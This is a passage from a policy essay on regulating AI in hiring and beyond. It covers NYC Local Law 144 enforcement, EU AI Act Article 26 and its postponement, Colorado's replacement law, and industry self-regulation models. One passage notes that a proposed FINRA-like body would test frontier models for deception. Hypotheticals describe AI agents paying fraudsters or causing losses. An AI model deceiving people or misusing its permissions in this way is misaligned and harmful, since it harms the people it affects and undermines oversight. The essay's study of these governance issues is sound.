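The department received two complaints in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The number may be low partly because complaints got lost. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Applicants also have little reason to complain if they never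 learn that software rejected them.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The 32 names came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so all 32 had at least tried to comply.

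In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. It declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. Without either step, the department has little basis for its belief that most employers comply.

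### A new commissioner with the same law

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission before becoming Mayor Zohran Mamdani's commissioner. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

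The city has done less to change the employers' duties. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, includes new rules on hidden fees and subscriptions but nothing on hiring tools. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, and places no new duty on private employers. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026) describes a proposed law that would let New Yorkers sue over unfair business practices. Rejected job applicants may not benefit, because the city's existing consumer law concerns goods and services that people buy.

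A bigger staff can correct only some of the law's weaknesses:

| Weakness of Local Law 144 | Source of the problem |
|---|---|
| Employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered | Drafting |
| The city keeps no central register of audits | Drafting |
| Employers need not act on a bad ratio | Drafting |
| Audits leave out age and disability | Drafting |
| Complaints go to the wrong office | Enforcement |
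| Officials overlook defects in published audits | Enforcement |
| Officials don't look for employers that publish nothing | Disputed |

Sources disagree about the last row. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department has this power but rarely uses it. Which account is right matters a good deal to an employer that has published nothing.

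Even a diligent inspector could not fine the second bank in the example, which bases 30% of its decision on the score. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns a job seeker's data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. The department wrote the three-part test in its own rules, so it could probably widen the test without waiting for the city council.

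### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's law comes closer to that proposal. Article 26 sets duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so software for ranking job applicants doesn't become exempt when a recruiter gives the ranking less weight. Developers can argue that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow preparatory task, but they can't use that exception for a system that profiles people.

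Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses software to shortlist nurses. Under Article 26 it would have to:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the system, and if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities
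- keep the logs the system generates automatically for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work

A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that assess people's credit, must also examine a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

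Some of these duties are hard to check. An inspector can ask for a training certificate but can't tell from it whether the manager reads the shortlists before approving them. The logs may help, because if there are 200 approvals in an hour, the hospital will struggle to argue that anyone was exercising judgment.

Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to publish an audit, so a rejected nurse would learn that software was involved but not its impact ratio. New York depends on the public to read reports and complain, while the EU depends more on inspectors. If those inspectors turn out to be few or slow, the European duties give journalists and researchers less to work with.

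### Which European duties apply now

Article 26 was due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes. The main dates for deployers are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most cases | 2 February 2025 |
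| Duty to disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 26 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains the new bans. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to wanting technical standards and guidelines ready first. That is a reasonable concern for a small deployer that wouldn't know what "sufficiently representative" data looks like. The postponement also means that the Act won't require competent oversight of the Lyon hospital's shortlisting software for another 16 months.

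Some applicants may wait longer. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A company that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside Article 26 for years, and inspections could not prevent this because the Act itself allows it.

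National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The amendment also gives the European Commission's AI Office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, which suggests that inspections may be late. But Article 26 doesn't yet apply to anyone, so its enforcement can't be judged yet.

### Colorado rewrites its law before using it

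Colorado has also postponed its duties for deployers. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess their effects every year. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and legislators delayed it from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but requires disclosure and record-keeping when automated tools influence important decisions about people. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with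 penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI doesn't have to file until the state finishes its rules. Developers and deployers can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will rely on governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. If so, voluntary standards will still matter in Colorado, partly as evidence in court.

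### What a law adds when hardly anyone checks

Employers that ignore Local Law 144 face almost no chance of a fine, so the law gives them little more reason to audit their software than a norm would. As with many voluntary commitments, the employers that comply may be those that already wanted to. The law may even be worse than a norm in one respect, because an employer that expects a bad result, and would have to publish it, has a reason not to test its software.

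But employers respond to legal duties for reasons other than the expected fine. A personnel manager who asks for money for a bias audit has a stronger case if a statute requires one, and the company's lawyers will probably support the request. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. In Britain, well-known device makers likewise changed their published policies without seeing anyone fined.

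Officials can also start enforcing a law that their predecessors neglected. Levine can pursue employers under Local Law 144 without new legislation from the city council, whereas a professional body would first have to persuade its members to accept penalties. Employers therefore take a risk if they assume that the chance of a fine will stay as low as it was in 2024.

Applicants can also put pressure on deployers by suing under older discrimination laws, though Local Law 144 doesn't let them sue over a missing audit. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after more than 100 rejections. In 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a second case, against the hiring software company Eightfold, over whether an AI score falls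 under a law on consumer reports. Both cases are against suppliers, but employers can face discrimination claims over the same decisions.

Federal agencies have posed less legal risk to employers since April 2025, when President Trump told them to give low priority to cases based only on a practice's unequal effects. New York State, by contrast, has amended its human rights law to cover practices with discriminatory effects, according to JD Supra. An employer that takes no action on a ratio of 0.7 could therefore comply with New York City's audit law and still lose a discrimination case.

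European workers have also used a general law while they wait for Article 26. EU data protection law restricts important decisions made entirely by computer and lets people challenge them in court. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had a union's support and knew they had lost their accounts, whereas a nurse who never hears back from a hospital may not suspect that software rejected her.

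## Industry bodies as regulators in chemicals, nuclear power and AI

The New York officials who checked employers' bias audits missed most of the defects that the state comptroller's staff found. Engineers usually understand their own technology better than regulators do, so some industries have created bodies that write safety rules and check whether members follow them. American chemical makers and nuclear power companies each did this after a disaster, with very different results. Several people now want a similar body for AI.

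### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary standards would govern AI better than traditional regulation as governments actually practise it, though they don't claim the result would be ideal. These standards are detailed specifications that companies, researchers and public-interest groups agree on in organisations such as ISO.

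Much of their argument is that government lacks the knowledge to regulate AI. Companies pay some newly qualified AI researchers as much as $800,000 a year, which agencies can't match, and a few generalists in government could not cover every use of AI. Voluntary standards can also compete. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi did instead because it had better range and speed. If a regulator had required Bluetooth, companies would have had to keep using it until the regulator changed the rule. Voluntary standards also cross borders more easily than laws, and each industry can write its own standards.

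Laptop makers had a commercial reason to adopt Wi-Fi, since a laptop without it is hard to sell, but many safety standards offer no such incentive. Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard for reducing bias may cost a company money and bring no immediate benefit. To get such standards adopted, they rely on public criticism, existing liability law and the threat of government intervention if companies do too little. Public criticism is a doubtful substitute for the other two, which are legal backstops, since it had little effect on the device makers that gave researchers no way to report flaws.

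Private standards can also be slow. The EU's AI Act leaves many technical details to European standards organisations, which missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. Companies have been deciding for themselves what compliance means. The essay proposes that any AI rule should let a regulator judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. Its clearest example of the danger is the Dutch tax authority, a deployer that used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the authority forced an early correction.

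Companies can also shape standards to suit themselves. Large firms have full-time standards staff, while a patients' group may not be able to send anyone to the meetings. Mueller and Yoo reply that lobbyists influence governments as well, and that chip makers, model developers and application companies often want different things. They suggest requiring agreement within each interest group, so that companies can't outnumber everyone else. This might produce a fairer standard, but companies could still ignore it.

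### Promises with penalties

A promise is worth more if breaking it is expensive. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, explored this idea with a mathematical model of two developers racing for a prize. Each either takes precautions, which cost time and money, or skips them and risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Suppose the prize is 100, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Ignoring smaller costs and benefits, a developer can expect to win:

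| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips them | 60 | 30 |

The payoff of 60 is 0.4 × 1.5 × 100, because the model measures winnings per unit of time, so finishing faster is worth more. A developer gains by skipping precautions whatever the rival does. Both therefore skip them and get 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by taking them.

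Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise counts only if both make it. If a developer breaks it, either the rival or an outside institution can penalise that developer by slowing it down. A developer that never promises faces no penalty. In simulations, this arrangement made unsafe behaviour less common in situations like the one in the table. But when punishing a cheater set the rival back a lot relative to the penalty's effect, some developers promised and then cheated.

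In the model, a developer does worse by refusing to commit to precautions, because a rival who was willing to commit then skips them too. The holdout gets 30, instead of the 60 it would get if the rival still took precautions, while two developers who keep their promise get 50 each. This protects careful developers from exploitation, but it leaves two companies taking risks instead of one. A hospital association would be unlikely to tell its members to drop their safeguards until every hospital joined.

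The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses. With the speeds in the example, skipping precautions is the best outcome for society under the model whenever the chance of disaster is below one in three (1 − 1/1.5), though the people a disaster would harm might disagree. The model gives a good reason to attach penalties to promises between competitors, but it is little help in working out how to protect anyone else.

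### Companies that stay outside

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, stresses the need to ensure that AI labs' decisions serve the public. He objects that the Joint Commitment lets developers define their own oversight, and the same objection applies to any body whose members write the rules. Steele (2026) draws a similar conclusion from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. He argues that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and that a badly designed system could benefit a few established companies at the public's expense.

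Even a body with good rules has no authority over companies that don't join. Suppose 90 of an industry's 100 companies join and halve the harm they cause, from 1 unit each to 0.5, while the other ten still cause 5 units each. The body can truthfully announce that 90% of the industry has halved its harm, but total harm has fallen by only about a third, from 140 units to 95, and the ten companies that didn't join now cause more than half of it.

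### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers responded the next year with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution, dangerous processes and emergency planning. For years, members largely assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for breaking the codes.

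Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the voluntary programme's results in a study published in 2000. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and gave more weight to the more harmful chemicals. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and industry, then tracked how actual releases compared with that estimate from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. Congress had created the inventory in 1986, partly because of Bhopal, and researchers could check the programme only because the law made companies disclose this data.

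Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies chose whether to join, and a heavy polluter may have more to gain from a respectable label. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme, but also that it reduced accidents by about 69%.

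Self-interest may explain the contrast. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can kill its staff, so the benefit B of preventing one is large even if nobody is checking. Steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme seems to have helped companies prevent accidents that they already had good reason to prevent, perhaps by spreading knowledge of how to do so.

The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies cover. Research on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that independent auditors certify, gives clearer evidence of certification's effect. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner companies are more likely to seek certification, but such corrections are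 never perfect. Outside checks probably help, but they might not have been enough to make Responsible Care effective.

### The nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against nuclear power and threatened every company that owned a reactor. Before the year was out, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American operator joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*:

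1. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. The engineers watch people work as well as reading records.
2. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5.
3. At an annual meeting, INPO's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.
4. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
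5. If a company still doesn't improve, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order its plant to close.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Pressure from peers worked much better once the shutdown was costing the company money every day.

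The industry's record improved greatly. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns because a reactor earns more when it keeps running.

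INPO has weaknesses too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid to a thin steel lining. Inspectors from both INPO and the commission had missed the damage. The public can't read INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to keep its copies secret. Secrecy encourages engineers to be frank with inspectors, but people who live near a plant can't check its grade and may never learn what it is. The commission can also depend too heavily on the industry. In the 1980s it relied on INPO to oversee staff training, until a court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules.

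### Why the results differed

| | Chemicals, to 2001 | Nuclear power | AI deployers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Association members, with many companies outside | Every operator, a few dozen in all | No single body for a very large and varied group |
| Effect of one company's accident on the others | Some damage to reputation | Could threaten the whole industry | Usually slight |
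| Checks | Mostly self-assessment | Regular visits by outside engineers | Rare outside regulated industries |
| Competition among members | Strong | Weak at first, because most had local monopolies | Often strong |
| Penalty for ignoring the body | Little | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible closure | None |

Comparing two industries can't establish which of these differences mattered most, but shared exposure helps explain why nuclear companies were willing to police one another. Suppose warning a careless operator costs 5 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost each other company 1,000, the warning is worth 10 to each, so any one of them would pay for it alone. The warning would be worth only 0.2 to each company if an accident cost it 20, so each would wait for another to give the warning.

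Federal law increased that exposure. Since 1975 it has required every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any American reactor costs more than the owner's insurance covers. The maximum contribution has risen from $5 million per reactor to more than $150 million. Chemical companies had no comparable obligation after Bhopal.

The developers of the most capable AI models resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and a catastrophe at one could bring strict laws for all. But they compete fiercely, so an engineer on loan from a rival might learn valuable secrets during an inspection. Deployers are far more numerous, and most would suffer little from another's failure. If a property company's agent pays a fraudster, tenants elsewhere won't stop renting flats, so other landlords have little reason to inspect the agent's permissions.

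### Private bodies with public powers

Most serious proposals for regulating AI try to combine private expertise with state authority. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in licensed private regulators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes such a body in more detail. Other proposals would rely on insurance or shield companies from lawsuits if they meet a standard.

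| Design | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | The private regulators, to meet goals set by government | The private regulators, under government supervision | The private regulators; government can withdraw their licences |
| Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | The standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails could not be deployed in the US |
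| Thomas | The industry body, subject to a federal supervisor's approval | The body's own examiners | The body for lesser breaches, the supervisor for major ones |
| Insurance | Insurers or standards organisations | Insurers or auditors | Insurers, through higher premiums or refusal of cover |
| Protection from lawsuits | An approved private body | The same body or an auditor | Courts, if a company without the protection harms someone |

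### A market in regulators

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the goal, and government measures the results. Because companies can't opt out, the plan is a way of carrying out a law rather than a substitute for one.

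Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, which would give regulators a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis because bond issuers paid for their ratings. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, government can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients cause too much harm, but this safeguard works only if officials can measure the harm.

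This is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose the limit is one serious error per 10,000 decisions, and a regulator's clients make 20,000 decisions a year, so the limit allows two errors. Even if the clients' true error rate is twice the limit, there is about a 24% chance that officials will see two or fewer errors in a given year. For rare catastrophes, waiting for enough data would do harm, because the catastrophes would have to happen first. Mueller and Yoo make the related objection to regulation by results that many AI risks don't reduce to a simple measure.

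The plan could cover ordinary deployers if the law named them. For example, a city could require every employer that uses hiring software to choose a licensed regulator, which would inspect how the employer uses the scores. Such a regulator might examine both banks in the New York example, however much weight each claimed to give the software.

### A FINRA for AI

FINRA's members fund it and help govern it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Most stockbroking firms that deal with the public must join, and FINRA's rules carry the force of law. An earlier essay in Lawfare recommended this kind of body for AI to address a collective action problem, like the one that discourages a developer from being the only one to delay a release.

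Under Hassabis's plan, developers of models above a certain capability level would at first submit them to the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangers such as hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory for release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger required it. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding, since the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

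The idea quickly gained support. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI broadly agreed with Hassabis on a rough framework, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry's help. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But a draft executive order to create such a regulator stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, and the administration has relied on the voluntary Joint Commitment.

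Critics doubt that such a body would be strict. Fortune (2026) quoted Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who expects conflicts of interest, and Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, who called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". Stockbroking offers a precedent. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many share prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and made investors pay more. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed in its duty to police the dealers, and the predecessor agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. Government supervision corrected the problem, but only after two economists noticed the missing prices and published their findings.

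Thomas tries to prevent capture through the board's design. He would give independent members a majority of two or three, similar to FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Each new independent member would need the support of both groups, so neither could fill the board with its allies. The supervisor, not the industry, would decide which developers must join. It could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, which would reduce the influence of any one developer's money.

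Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, are less confident that a well-composed board is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would have industry fund shared testing equipment, but no AI company would help pay for defining a safe model, and public-interest organisations would do the evaluations. They would also tie companies' funding to guaranteed access for evaluators, since an evaluator that sees only what a developer chooses to show it isn't really independent. This seems a stronger protection than a majority of two on a board, but it requires somebody outside the industry to pay for the standards year after year.

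Thomas argues that companies would have one good reason to support enforcement, since they want their rivals inspected. This is plausible when a rule costs one developer more than another, but less so when it is expensive for all of them, because every member would then benefit from lax enforcement.

The body would do little to regulate ordinary deployers. Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, and his tests cover the model, not how a customer uses it. The property company could still let a model that passed every test change contractors' bank details. Thomas goes further for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Deployers could use only models on an approved list and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. Even under his plan, nobody would check whether a hospital's staff read the recommendations they approve.

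### Insurance and protection from lawsuits

Insurance can influence companies that no AI standards body would ever inspect. Suppose a company's email agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss to people who could successfully sue, for an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If safeguards cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $2,500, and an insurer could reduce the annual premium by up to $7,500. At that discount, safeguards costing $3,000 would be worth buying. The company can see this from its yearly premium without having to imagine a rare disaster.

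Some insurers and start-ups are trying to build a market for AI insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, publishes a safety standard for AI agents and links insurance to audits against it. The nuclear industry similarly links premiums to inspection grades, but engineers from other plants help inspect each reactor, and operators have few alternatives to the industry's mutual insurer. A company buying cover for an AI agent can choose a less demanding insurer or go uninsured.

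The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for safety advice may lose the customer, now safer, to a competitor. Insurers also lack the years of claims data on AI agents needed to learn which safeguards work, which helps explain why some prefer to exclude AI from coverage altogether.

This approach depends on liability. If the strangers who received false invoices can't trace who sent them or can't afford to sue, the insurer expects no claim and has no reason to ask about safeguards. A small company with few assets may also see little point in insuring against a judgment it couldn't pay. Government can close some of these gaps by making insurance compulsory, as it does for drivers, but that also requires a law.

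Protection from lawsuits rewards companies rather than imposing a cost on them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Its original version would have given developers of certified systems a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This could attract companies that would ignore a voluntary standard, because the protection is valuable and only the state can grant it. But if the standard is weak, injured people bear the losses while the company remains protected.

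A milder version already exists. Mueller and Yoo point out that American courts may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a company was reasonably careful. This gives a deployer some reason to follow the standard, but an injured customer can still argue that the standard was too weak or that the company should have noticed a danger the standard didn't cover.
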